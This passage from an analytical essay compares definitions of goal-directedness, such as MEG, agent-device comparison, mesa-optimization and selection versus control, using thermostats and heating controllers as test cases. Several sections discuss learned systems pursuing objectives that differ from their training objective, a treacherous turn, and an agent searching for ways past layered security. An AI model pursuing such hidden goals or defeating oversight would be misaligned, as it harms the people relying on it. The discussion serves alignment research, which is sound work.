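In one experiment, they lengthened the goal from one square to four and measured the goal-directedness of the best policy at each length. For the true reward, the score fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 21.4 with two and 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. They say the score generally fell because, when many policies would do well at a task, doing well is weaker evidence that a system is trying to. When they searched for the utility function that best predicted each policy, the scores stayed between about 32 and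 35. The best policy always went for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal predicted it better than the true one.

In the one-square version, the search found a utility function that scored 34.3, although the true reward scores 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues represent the candidate utility functions with a neural network and improve them step by step, which can end at a function that is good but not the best. They therefore treat the result as a lower bound.

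In their other experiment, they made policies worse by adding random moves. With randomness set to 0.1, the true reward scored only 2.4, while the best utility function the search found scored 26.1. At 0.5, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. A score of 2.4 seems very low for a policy that usually makes the best move, probably because a few random steps beside a cliff lose a lot of points. The algorithm calculates the score by adjusting β until the model policy earns as much on average as the real one. If the real policy earns little because of a few disasters, the model that matches it will be close to random and will predict the many good moves badly. So for some tasks, MEG may rate a system as barely goal-directed because its rare mistakes lose so many points.

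The CliffWorld scores are larger than the mouse's because CliffWorld involves many decisions and MEG sums over them. A thermostat that acts correctly in a hundred separate rooms would score 100 × ln 2, about 69, which is more than any of these policies. That score would be a poor reason to call the thermostat more goal-directed than a policy that can find its way past a cliff. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as an amount of evidence, and a long record can provide a lot of evidence for a very simple goal.

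### What the modeller has to choose

MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. Any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if the target is its own actions and the class of utility functions is rich enough. They conclude that it wouldn't be very informative to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. A system may also get a misleadingly low score if it is strongly directed towards something nobody thought to measure.

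A thermostat's dial is easy to leave out of the target, but omitting it can change the score. Suppose a room is at 19 °C and the dial is equally likely to be at 17 or 21. The thermostat turns the heater on only when the dial is at 21. If the target is the room's temperature alone, the score is 0, because no preference about temperature can explain why the device heats the room at one setting and not the other. If the target also includes the dial, the score is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues make this point about AI systems that take instructions, whose goal-directedness is fully measured only when the target includes the instruction.

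The modeller must also decide which options the system has. Dennett's lectern scores 0 if staying put is its only option, since there is nothing to predict. But if the modeller lists "stay" and "walk away" as its options, it scores 0.69 for the goal of staying. The modeller leaves out walking because lecterns are known to be unable to walk, which is knowledge about how they work.

Even with sensible variables, MEG doesn't always identify which of several linked outcomes a system is pursuing. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects one variable only through another, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer variable as towards the further one. If a thermostat affects the householder's comfort only through the air temperature, it scores at least as high for air temperature as for comfort. They consider this useful because a goal about next week should already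 produce evidence tomorrow. But it also means a high score for temperature doesn't rule out a goal further along the chain.

The score also depends on how often each situation comes up. Suppose the room starts cold only 10% of the time, and the thermostat is dead, so the heater never comes on. The room is still comfortable 90% of the time, and the dead thermostat scores 0.37 for comfort, nearly twice the score of the thermostat that responds correctly 80% of the time. If the room started cold half the time, the dead thermostat would score 0. It scores 0.37 here only because the measure uses a coin toss as the standard of chance.

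MacDermott and colleagues warn about this too. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a single different choice at the start leads them into different situations. They suggest that changing a system's circumstances might separate its true goals from ones that happened to fit, but leave this for later work. They also note that the calculation requires trying out different policies in the system's environment, and may take too much computing for complex systems. They think that understanding a system's internal algorithm could avoid some of these problems, but that behavioural methods were more practical when they wrote.

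### Comparing a goal with a mechanical rule

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) bases its definition on comparing how well a mechanical rule and a goal predict a system's behaviour. MEG does not make this comparison for the thermostat. The paper calls a system a "device" when we describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" when we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. Its method gives the probability, for a particular observer, that a system is an agent.

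The observer starts with a collection of possible mechanical rules and a collection of possible goals, and gives each a weight. Each rule assigns a probability to the behaviour the observer has seen. So does each goal, once the observer has worked out the best actions for achieving it and allowed for some mistakes. Write M_d for the weighted average over the rules and M_g for the weighted average over the goals. If the observer initially thinks that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

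P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Ideally, a rule that takes ℓ bits to write down would get a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that each extra bit halves the weight. A long list of instructions that fits the behaviour perfectly can then rank below a short statement of a goal that fits it slightly less well.

Orseau and colleagues tested a simpler version in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A triangle moved along paths the experimenters chose. Under the mechanical rules, each move depended on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules even without randomness. The table gives −ln of the probability of each path under the two kinds of explanation, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

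| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

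The straight path to the magenta balloon is about 940 times as likely under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The evidence for an agent is even stronger for the inefficient path to the blue balloon, because that balloon is hard to reach and a simple reaction to walls would be unlikely to get there. The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only because the method allows goals to change. With fixed goals, the agent figure is 92.1 and the device explanation fits the path better.

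The method assumes that every system is either an agent or a device, so it labels a system even when neither explanation fits. For the random path, it gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, but guessing each move at random would score 138.6, which is better than either explanation.

The triangle's path along the walls is the case most like a thermostat. Orseau and colleagues say the triangle seems less like an agent once we see that a simple rule describes what it does, though one might be tempted to say it wants to avoid walls. That is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't quite test it, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals and the triangle therefore could not be identified as an agent with that goal.

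### The thermostat on a knife edge

Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on the "knife edge" between devices and agents. We can describe it as a device that starts heating when the temperature falls below the setting, or as an agent that keeps the temperature near the setting, and the descriptions are about equally simple. They contrast the thermostat with a falling stone. Someone who says the stone wants to reach the ground must still explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the whole path.

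In a room that starts cold or warm, a thermostat can follow only four mechanical rules without randomness: heat when cold, heat when warm, always heat, and never heat. Each rule has a matching goal: comfort, discomfort, the hottest possible room, and the coolest possible room. An agent with one of these goals would do exactly what the matching rule does. If the observer weights all the rules and goals equally and allows for no mistakes, the probability that a working thermostat is an agent is ½. Further observation cannot change this probability, because the rule and the goal predict the same behaviour.

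Only the weights matter in a case like this. If the observer drops discomfort as too strange a goal to consider, the probability rises to 4/7, or 57%. If the rule "heat when cold" is three bits shorter than the goal "keep the room comfortable", the rule gets eight times the weight and the probability falls to 1/9. If the goal is three bits shorter, the probability rises to 8/9. Which is shorter depends on the language the observer writes them in. For example, the goal will be long in a language with no word for temperature, unless the observer defines one.

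The gap between a real thermostat's switching temperatures can provide evidence that it is a device rather than an agent. A desire for any temperature from 19.5 to 20.5 °C doesn't predict whether the heater will be on or off within that range, so it gives each setting a probability of ½. The mechanical rule always predicts the setting correctly. Each observation within the range therefore halves the odds that the thermostat is an agent. If the odds were even to begin with, ten observations make it 1,024 times as likely to be a device as an agent.

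A defender of the thermostat's goal could extend it to keeping the room in that range with as little switching as possible. The thermostat should then leave the heater alone until the temperature reaches one end of the range. This goal predicts the same behaviour as the rule, so the evidence again supports both equally. But it is longer than the original goal, and we had to look at the rule to find it. The method may still classify the thermostat as an agent for some observers, but it gives them no particular reason to expect that result.

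Under this method, a system that only reacts to its inputs can still count as goal-directed. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network can play well without looking ahead through possible moves. It turns a position into a move, as a thermostat turns a temperature into a switch setting. But a mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so the method strongly favours explaining it by its goal. The same applies to Dennett's improved thermostat, which buys fuel and looks for draughts. A list of its reactions would be very long, but its goal would still be roughly to keep people warm cheaply.

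The comparison is difficult because a mechanical rule can be any computer program, including one that takes a goal, calculates the best action and carries it out. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device, and this description is longer only by the length of the general-purpose planner. So an agent explanation can beat a device explanation by only a limited amount, however much evidence there is. Orseau and colleagues consider also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But this penalty would not count the time their agents spend planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. They give no independent reason for doubling it, and such adjustments could decide whether a borderline case like the thermostat counts as an agent.

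### Attributing beliefs as well as goals

MEG, like the gridworld experiments, takes the actual effects of a system's actions as given and varies only the goal. Dennett's predictor also has to work out what the system believes. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) attribute beliefs and goals together by describing an imaginary world in which the system's behaviour would be the best possible.

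They call this imaginary world a "teleo-environment". At each step it receives the system's action and sends back an input, such as a temperature reading. It also produces a signal of success or failure, which the system can't observe. The goal is to maximise the probability of at least one success. If the system's actual policy is optimal in this imaginary world, we may consistently treat it as believing it lives there and wanting that success. The imaginary world need not resemble the real one.

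We could imagine that an inspector will visit at one unknown minute during the winter, and that the thermostat succeeds if the room is comfortable at that minute. The best way to succeed is to keep the room comfortable all the time. Because the thermostat gets no signal when the inspector has come, it has to keep doing this until winter ends.

With MEG, we can describe the backwards thermostat only as avoiding comfort. If we also consider beliefs, we can say that it wants the room to be comfortable and believes that its switch controls an air conditioner. This may even be the more natural description, since connecting an air-conditioning thermostat to a heater would produce exactly this behaviour. If we then connect it to an air conditioner in a house that gets too hot, the first description predicts that it will learn, if it can, to leave the air conditioner off when the room is hot. The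 second predicts that it will behave as before and turn the air conditioner on. A simple thermostat will do this whichever description we use, so we learn little about it from this test.

McGregor and colleagues also work out how the attributed beliefs should change as new inputs arrive. The system must do Bayesian updating and also assume that it has not yet succeeded. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it has already succeeded, in which case action A would bring a second success, and a 10% chance that it hasn't, in which case only action B would help. It should choose B, because a second success adds nothing. An observer would consistently describe it as acting on the belief that it has not succeeded, although that belief is probably false. This happens because an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system thinks something is likely or only worth acting on.

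Adding beliefs makes the emptiness problem worse. McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, though it may be trivial. They also prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. The proof uses a world in which the system can no longer succeed if it ever departs from its actual behaviour. This is Shah's method with strange beliefs added to the strange goal. For example, a thermostat that is stuck on can be interpreted as believing that turning the heater off even once would make success impossible.

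They present the result as a challenge to the approach in *Agents and Devices*, because it means that agents have no distinctive behaviour by which an observer could recognise them. The challenge is serious for a method that checks only whether some goal fits the behaviour, but less so for one that also takes the length of the description into account. To say that the stuck thermostat fears turning the heater off, we must first state the rule "always on" and then add a story about hope and ruin. The rule alone is shorter and predicts just as much, so the story should get very little weight.

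McGregor and colleagues say that their framework lacks Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that accounting for systems' limited abilities would capture this idea. A policy can be the best possible with a given amount of memory, even if more memory would allow a better one. For example, a strip that stores only whether the heater is on can't learn that the room cools faster on windy nights. Their framework also can't distinguish equivalent beliefs, such as that a jar holds seven biscuits and that the square of the number of biscuits is 49.

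They nevertheless think that thermostats belong in a theory of agency. They study what it means to treat something "as if" it were an agent, and leave open whether a true agent must have something more. They argue that even if sceptics are right that a thermostat lacks some essential property, it is worth explaining in what sense it behaves like an agent. Both a working thermostat and the stuck one easily qualify as agents in this "as if" sense.

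### Which behavioural definitions admit the thermostat

If the target is comfort, MEG counts the working thermostat as goal-directed and gives it the highest possible score. This fits the looser reading of Dennett, on which reliable prediction is enough. The drawback is that a device that can do only one thing gets the highest score, and whether broken devices get it too depends on the choice of target. *Agents and Devices* follows the stricter reading and may exclude the thermostat because the thermostat's mechanical rule is so short. It probably does exclude it if the observer knows about the gap between the temperatures at which the thermostat switches on and off.

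Neither definition distinguishes the bimetallic strip from the small computer that imitates it. An observer who found the computer's program might describe the device as choosing between two predicted temperatures, but the short rule about 19.5 and 20.5 °C would still predict everything it did.

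## Definitions that require internal search

The bimetallic strip and the small computer that imitates it have the same policy, so no behavioural measure can separate them, but a definition that requires internal search can. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the best-known such definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". They stress that being an optimizer depends on the algorithm a system runs and is "not a property of its input-output behavior".

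Hubinger and colleagues give a bottle cap as an example of something that fails the definition. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't optimize for that, because it doesn't search through anything. It was optimized by a person, who searched through possible tools for one that would hold the water in. Hubinger and colleagues call what a system was optimized to do its "purpose", and what it optimizes for, if anything, its "goal".

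On this definition, the thermostat has a purpose but no goal. It arguably represents its objective, as the distance between its two contacts, but it only compares the room's temperature with a threshold. It doesn't score "heater on" and "heater off" and pick the better one. The researcher Abram Demski draws a similar line between selection, which searches through a set of options, and control, which acts without searching, as a guided missile does.

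### The objective a system uses and the one it appears to pursue

In machine learning, engineers don't write a neural network's rules by hand. A learning algorithm searches through possible settings of the numbers inside the network, called weights, to improve the network's score on some objective. This search makes the learning algorithm an optimizer. The network it produces may only react to its inputs, like a thermostat, or it may run a search of its own, in which case Hubinger and colleagues call it a "mesa-optimizer". No programmer chooses a mesa-optimizer's objective, so it may differ from the one used in training.

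Suppose engineers train a system to reach the doors in a series of mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. The system might learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and nobody could tell which in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, it might go skilfully to the furniture.

The paper also separates the objective a system uses in its search from its "behavioral objective", the one it appears to pursue. An observer who could infer goals perfectly from behaviour would find the second. Even a brick has a behavioural objective, but it may be no more than "do whatever this brick does", which is Shah's recipe again. Hubinger and colleagues expect optimizers to have more meaningful behavioural objectives. They allow for exceptions, and the thermostat is one, because it does no search but "keep the room near 20 °C" tells a householder a lot. Their main worry is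 a system that consistently pushes the world in a dangerous direction, and they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

Heating controllers show how the two objectives can differ. Schilt, Meister and Schuetz (2026), in *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control*, simulated two controllers in a two-storey house in Zurich over six days. Every ten minutes, each controller used a simple model of the house to find the heating plan with the lowest penalty over the next 12 hours. The penalty depended only on the gap between the room and its target temperature for one controller, and only on heating power for the other, as long as the room stayed within set limits.

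The controller that minimised power consumed 603 kWh, and the one that minimised discomfort consumed 590 kWh. Schilt and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because the penalty was the square of the power. Under that rule, two hours at 1 kW incurred half the penalty of one hour at 2 kW, so the controller avoided short bursts of high power and ended up using slightly more heat. Someone who saw only the heating bills would misidentify the controller designed to save power, but anyone who read the program could identify it correctly.

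### A thermostat and a controller that plans

A predictive controller is a good comparison for the thermostat. *Occupant-Oriented Demand Response with Multi-Zone Thermal Building Control* (2023) notes that an on-off controller with two switching temperatures works without forecasts or models, whereas a predictive controller needs both.

Imagine two identical houses, each with a 6 kW heater that is either on or off. One has the bimetallic thermostat. The other has a predictive controller, which repeats these steps every minute:

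1. Read the room's temperature and the weather forecast for the next 12 hours.
2. Simulate plans for switching the heater on and off.
3. Discard plans that let the room leave the range from 19.5 to 20.5 °C.
4. Pick the cheapest plan that remains.
5. Carry out the first minute of it.

The house pays a flat fee for heat, so the only cost is the wear from switching. If two plans cost the same, the controller picks the one that leaves the heater alone for longer. Its model of the house is a simpler version of the one Schilt and colleagues used:

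C · dT/dt = H · (T_out − T) + Q

T is the room's temperature, T_out is the outside temperature, and Q is the heater's power. C is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree, here 5 kWh. H is the rate at which the house loses heat for each degree of difference between T and T_out, here 0.25 kW.

Suppose the temperature outside stays at 5 °C. The cheapest comfortable plan is to switch only when the room reaches one end of the range, since switching earlier brings the next switch forward. The room cools for about 80 minutes, then warms for about two and a quarter hours. The thermostat produces the same cycle, so someone who watched both houses through a month of this weather would see no difference.

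Now suppose that both rooms are at 20.1 °C and cooling, with the heaters off, when a new forecast arrives. In half an hour the temperature outside will drop to −6 °C and stay there for eight hours. At −6 °C a room at 20 °C loses 6.5 kW, more than the heater supplies, so it will cool even with the heater on. The model gives these results:

| | Thermostat | Predictive controller |
|---|---|---|
| Heater comes on after | 41 minutes | 4 minutes |
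| Room when the cold arrives | 19.7 °C | 20.2 °C |
| Room when the cold ends | 19.0 °C | 19.5 °C |

The predictive controller starts heating while the room is still warm, because in its simulations every plan that starts later ends with a cold room. The thermostat starts heating only when the room cools to 19.5 °C, which is too late to keep it from getting cold.

The two devices differ in behaviour, though only by half a degree, so a behavioural definition can also tell them apart if it considers all weather and counts the forecast as an input. The example shows that steady weather is a poor test of what is inside a controller, but not that two devices could behave alike in every situation and still differ in whether they have a goal.

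### The same behaviour without the search

A heating controller can choose the same actions as one that searches, without searching while it runs. *Deep Learning Explicit Differentiable Predictive Control Laws for Buildings* (2021) attributes the lack of low-cost predictive control in buildings to the computing power needed to run a search in each one. If the model is linear and the cost is quadratic, engineers can do the search in advance, because the best action is a fixed function of the current state, made of many pieces, each with a simple formula. They calculate the function once and store it, and the controller then only looks up the right piece. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, proved that a neural network of a certain size can represent such a function exactly. They wanted to use networks partly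 to save memory, since the number of pieces can grow exponentially with how far ahead the controller looks.

A third house could have a controller that stores the answer the second would reach for each combination of temperature, heater setting and forecast. When the new forecast arrives, this controller turns the heater on after four minutes without simulating or comparing anything. Hubinger and colleagues say that a model that only stores the right output for every input is never a mesa-optimizer, so on their definition the second controller has a goal but the third does not. Block's lookup machine raised the same problem for intelligence, and although nobody could build that machine, engineers do build small controllers that work this way.

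*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) suggests why it matters which of these two controllers is in the house. It treats goals as representations that guide rational behaviour and can combine with other goals and with new knowledge. For example, a person who wants to run the Boston marathon and also wants to avoid injury can combine these into the goal of running it uninjured, and plan for that.

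Suppose the householder wants the boiler silent from midnight until one o'clock. An engineer can add one rule to the planning controller so that it discards any plan with the heater on during that hour. If it is 5 °C outside, the controller will then heat the room to about 20.2 °C by midnight so that it is still comfortable at one. The stored controller can't use such a rule, so someone would have to recalculate all its answers. A timer on the thermostat would silence the boiler at midnight but wouldn't warm the room beforehand. *The syntax and semantics of goals* points out more generally that combining the best policies for two separate goals is different from acting well on the combined goal.

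A system that searches can serve a new goal or use a new fact straight away, which is a good practical reason to care about search. A defender of behavioural definitions could reply that responding to new instructions is behaviour too. That is true, but the relevant behaviour would then include what the system would do after an engineer altered its program, and few people would count that as part of its policy.

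### Ngo's six abilities

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks the definition by internal search is a promising start but too coarse. It is unclear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The definition also does not distinguish a person who plans from a learning algorithm that improves a network by small steps. Ngo instead lists six abilities that together make a system a goal-directed agent. The table applies them to the first two houses.

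| Ability | Thermostat | Predictive controller |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness: understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | none | hardly any, though its model includes the heater's effect |
| Planning: considering many possible courses of action, including long ones | none | yes, but only heating schedules |
| Consequentialism: choosing between plans by the value of their outcomes | none | yes |
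| Scale: taking account of effects far away and in the long term | none | one house for 12 hours |
| Coherence: working as a whole towards the plan it judges best | no internal conflict, but no plan either | yes |
| Flexibility: adapting plans as circumstances change | none, since it always follows one rule | yes, within a few options |

Ngo treats each ability as a matter of degree and doesn't claim the list is precise or complete. A calculator probably has none of the six, and a satnav that reroutes drivers around traffic is consequentialist to a limited extent. Like the calculator, the thermostat probably has none. It runs the heater for longer when someone opens a window, but it follows the same rule in everything it does.

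The predictive controller fully meets the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* but scores only moderately on Ngo's list. Ngo wanted to know which AI systems would seek power as a means to their goals, which depends heavily on self-awareness and scale. Internal search alone doesn't make a system dangerous. For example, nobody expects the predictive controller to resist being switched off, because its model has no term for that and none of its plans could prevent it.

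### Four claims that cannot all be true

In 2021, three researchers who reviewed the alignment literature on goal-directedness noticed that behavioural and structural accounts conflict over the thermostat. The conflict comes down to four claims:

1. Every intentional system is goal-directed.
2. A thermostat is an intentional system.
3. Every goal-directed system runs an internal search.
4. A thermostat runs no internal search.

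The first two claims imply that a thermostat is goal-directed. Together with the third, they imply that it runs an internal search, which the fourth denies. Giving up any one of the four claims removes the contradiction. The reviewers concluded that nobody could hold that all goal-directed systems run an internal search, or that all systems that run one are goal-directed, without rejecting half of the literature.

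The reviewers arrived at the first claim by extending Dennett's criterion, which covers beliefs and desires, to goals. The extension is small, because he counted goals among desires, but someone could accept his criterion as the definition of a technical term and still reject the extension. They would say that the thermostat is an intentional system, in the sense that we can predict it by treating it as rational, but that this leaves open whether it has a goal. Hubinger and colleagues could say this. Searle and Block would have to reject the first claim if "intentional system" means only a system whose behaviour we can predict from the intentional stance, since both hold that behaviour is not enough for a mind.

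People who prefer the stricter reading of Dennett can reject the second claim, because the intentional stance predicts a thermostat no better than one short rule about switching temperatures does. Bennett's unity condition supports the same conclusion. They can then keep a behavioural definition that excludes the thermostat, but this doesn't settle the dispute about search. The controller in the third house prepares for cold weather without following a short rule or running a search. If the four claims are about that controller instead of the thermostat, they conflict again.

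Dennett would give up the third claim, as would anyone who accepts a high MEG score as proof of a goal. The claim also has the least support among the people who are supposed to hold it. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "goal" for optimizers, but they doubt that coherent behaviour requires search. Ngo's list includes planning and consequentialism, which together amount to a search, but a system could score low on both and still count as goal-directed to some degree.

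Hardly anyone would give up the fourth claim. If a thermostat counts as searching because its designer searched, then so does a bottle cap.

The contradiction also depends on "goal-directed" meaning the same thing in the first and third claims. If it means "predictable from a goal" in one and "searching for ways to reach a goal" in the other, all four claims can be true. Both sides then have to say which meaning they intend when they argue that goal-directed AI is dangerous.

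### Do people have a stored objective?

*Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, a post on an online forum for alignment researchers, objects that humans do not meet the definition of a mesa-optimizer, although *Risks from Learned Optimization* uses them as an example of mesa-optimizers produced by evolution. The post argues that most human optimization is implicit. In the discussion, its author adds that a brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives when making a decision, so habits and rules of thumb must already have ruled out most options. The author also sees little reason to think that the brain scores even these few against an explicit objective.

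One reader replied that people sometimes optimize explicitly, such as when trying to get out of debt. The same reader later described three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol would walk through an open door but never plans an escape. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on an escape. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail at once, a 1 in 100,000 chance. Bob, like Alice, will look for a way to make all five fail together. The guards should therefore worry about Bob, even though search explains little of his behaviour.

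This is a good reply if the definition applies to particular stretches of thinking, since during his hour Bob compares plans by whether they would get him out. It is less helpful for identifying Bob's overall goal, because he may want different things at other times and have no single objective by which to rank them all.

Engineers also build mixtures of this kind. *Model Predictive Control of Discrete-Continuous Energy Systems via Generalized Disjunctive Programming* (2020) describes a planner that chooses the set point of an ordinary thermostat, which turns the heater on when the room is a little below that temperature and off when it is a little above. The combined system runs a search, but the thermostat that switches the heater doesn't.

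### Can rules of thumb do as well as search?

If a system can be just as capable and just as dangerous without a search, then a definition that requires one will miss cases that matter. A sequel to the post about humans, *malign generalization without internal search*, imagines a lunar lander that learned to land on pads that were always red. It follows three rules:

- red ground to the left: left thruster at 45%, right thruster at 50%;
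- red ground to the right: left thruster at 50%, right thruster at 45%;
- red ground directly below: both at 35%.

This policy is about as simple as a thermostat's. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander will steer competently into the crater. It fails in the same way as the system that looked for red things in the maze, but without any internal search.

Hubinger replied that a system would still need to optimize to become capable enough to pose a serious risk, though he was quite uncertain about this. The post had also described a more powerful agent that picks a routine to suit its situation, including routines that prove theorems or find the fastest route to Paris. Hubinger thought this was just optimization with an objective that changes from case to case. The author answered that one could also copy out a calculator's source code and call that its objective, and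 that this description would be true but add nothing.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives a simple model of when search is worth having. Suppose that training can supply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration, and that the system will face N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Training can spend f(x) bits on building a search that contributes x bits in every situation, and divide the rest among the situations. Each one then gets

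(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². With two kinds of situation, the best value of x is 1, so training should put only 1 bit into the search. With 20 kinds, the best value is 10, and training should put in all 100 bits. These figures are arbitrary, and Hubinger and colleagues call the model a toy with questionable assumptions. But it explains why a thermostat, which faces one kind of situation, can do without a search, and why a chess player might need one.

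They also guessed that a network that played chess well without a built-in search would probably have to learn something like one. Some evidence now supports this. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program, but its network also plays well alone, rated between about 2,100 and 2,300 on the chess site Lichess. Earlier researchers found that the network represents future moves internally and uses them to choose its next one.

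But Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network doesn't always play the move that this look-ahead favours. They read off the move the network would have made at each of its 15 layers, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions. In 97% of them, the network estimated a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the one it chose. Its last layers had shifted towards safe play, and when they pushed the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

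A heating controller could fail in a similar way. Suppose someone installs a bimetallic strip in the second house to cut off the heater above 20 °C. The controller will still simulate plans and pick the one that warms the room before the cold arrives, but the heater will stay off. A structural definition must therefore require both that the search takes place and that it controls what the system does.

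### What counts as "search" and "represented"?

Hubinger and colleagues admitted that there was "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, and that this would make it hard to tell whether a given network was one. Researchers also disagree about how search relates to optimization. In a discussion of *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, one participant treats the two as nearly the same thing, while another counts search as one kind of optimization among several.

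The term "search" is imprecise even for the predictive controller, which seems to be a clear case of it. Over 12 hours in ten-minute steps, an on-off heater has 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹, possible schedules, so the controller has to rule out most of them without simulating them. With a linear model, a quadratic cost and no limits on power or temperature, a formula gives the best plan directly, so the controller never compares plans. If having a goal required comparing plans, the controller would lose its goal when its task became easier, which would be strange.

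The word "represented" is hard to apply to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how this network plans, although nobody had programmed it to. It builds paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, removes paths that run into obstacles, and lets the strongest remaining path suppress the others. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold these paths reduced the share of puzzles it solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels. They conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist, which nobody had shown by 2019.

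Training penalised the network for every step, and it tends to take short paths, but Taufeeque and colleagues found no stored value that falls as a path gets longer. The network takes short paths because they usually connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer of two paths. So the network represents the targets, but its preference for short paths exists only in how its planning runs, a little like the thermostat's preference for 20 °C, which exists only as a distance between contacts.

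One reply is to use the test that *The syntax and semantics of goals* suggests, which counts an objective as represented if it can combine with other goals and new knowledge. The planning controller's comfort range passes. The thermostat's contacts mostly fail because, although turning the dial changes the target, no setting will make the device prepare for a cold night. This test is more exact than asking whether an objective is "explicit", but it makes representation a matter of degree.

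Rajcic and Søgaard raise a problem that the test doesn't solve, which is how to distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. They argue that this is as hard to do by looking inside a system as by watching it, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. This conclusion seems too strong for the predictive controller, whose program specifies its temperature range to the decimal place. The objection is more serious for trained networks. Arghal and colleagues decoded a rough map that included the goal square, along with plans several steps long, from the activity inside the language model in their maze. That is evidence that the model represents where the goal is, but not that it scores plans against an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was still unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize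 a goal.

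## Definitions based on control, adaptation or the observer's choices

A definition that requires internal search excludes the thermostat, but it also excludes the stored controller that warms the house before a cold night. Several researchers have looked for a definition that includes capable systems like this controller but not everything an observer can describe as having a goal. Most of them write about "optimizing systems" or "agents", where an agent is roughly a system that acts in pursuit of a goal.

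### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, a reply to Hubinger and colleagues, Demski (2019) argued that the word "optimizer" covers two different things. Selection means trying many options and keeping the best. For example, a program that looks for good settings for a neural network tries and scores many sets of numbers, then outputs one. It can go back to any option, and its bad attempts do no harm because only the final output matters. Control means acting in the world with no second try. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile. Each turn affects where the missile can go next, and by the time anyone knows how good the whole path was, it is too late to change it.

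A thermostat is a controller in this sense because it can't heat the room for an evening, measure the result, and then go back and try the same evening with the heater off.

In a passage headed "Bottlecaps & Thermostats", Demski goes through a series of cases, roughly from the least agent-like to the most:

- A bottle cap has no useful sensors and no way of acting on anything.
- A thermostat has a sensor, a way of acting, and a rule for correcting things when the sensor shows that they are off.
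- A plant is like a very complex thermostat. It has no obvious stored target, but it achieves complicated goals in a complicated environment.
- A guided missile may use a simple model to track its target, but it probably steers by a formula without comparing plans.
- A chess program compares a great many moves before it plays one.

Only the chess program has a goal under the definition by internal search. Demski thought that things become agent-like somewhere short of internal search, but didn't say where. A definition that requires search puts the plant and the missile in the same class as the far less capable bottle cap. It could also miss a dangerous AI system, because Demski thought that a trained system might push powerfully towards the wrong outcome through control alone. Its behaviour could be badly out of line with what people wanted, even though it would not plan a "treacherous turn",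 in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so.

Demski suggested that someone might invent a measure of "control power" that would give bottle caps a very low score and thermostat-like systems a high one. Such a measure would be hard to construct. A selection process chooses from a list of options, so an observer can compare its choice with a random one from the list. A thermostat has no such list and takes only one path, so the observer has to decide what else it might have done and which results count as good, as MEG also requires.

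The distinction is also vague, and Demski found exceptions to every attempt to make it exact. One attempt defined selection as getting perfect feedback on each option, but a chess program can only estimate how good a move is, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. Another defined control as a process in which earlier choices affect what later ones can achieve. Someone choosing between slot machines with fixed odds has the same options every time, yet Demski counts this as control because each loss is real. Demski considered that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and admitted to being "still somewhat confused".

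### The room and the thermostat together

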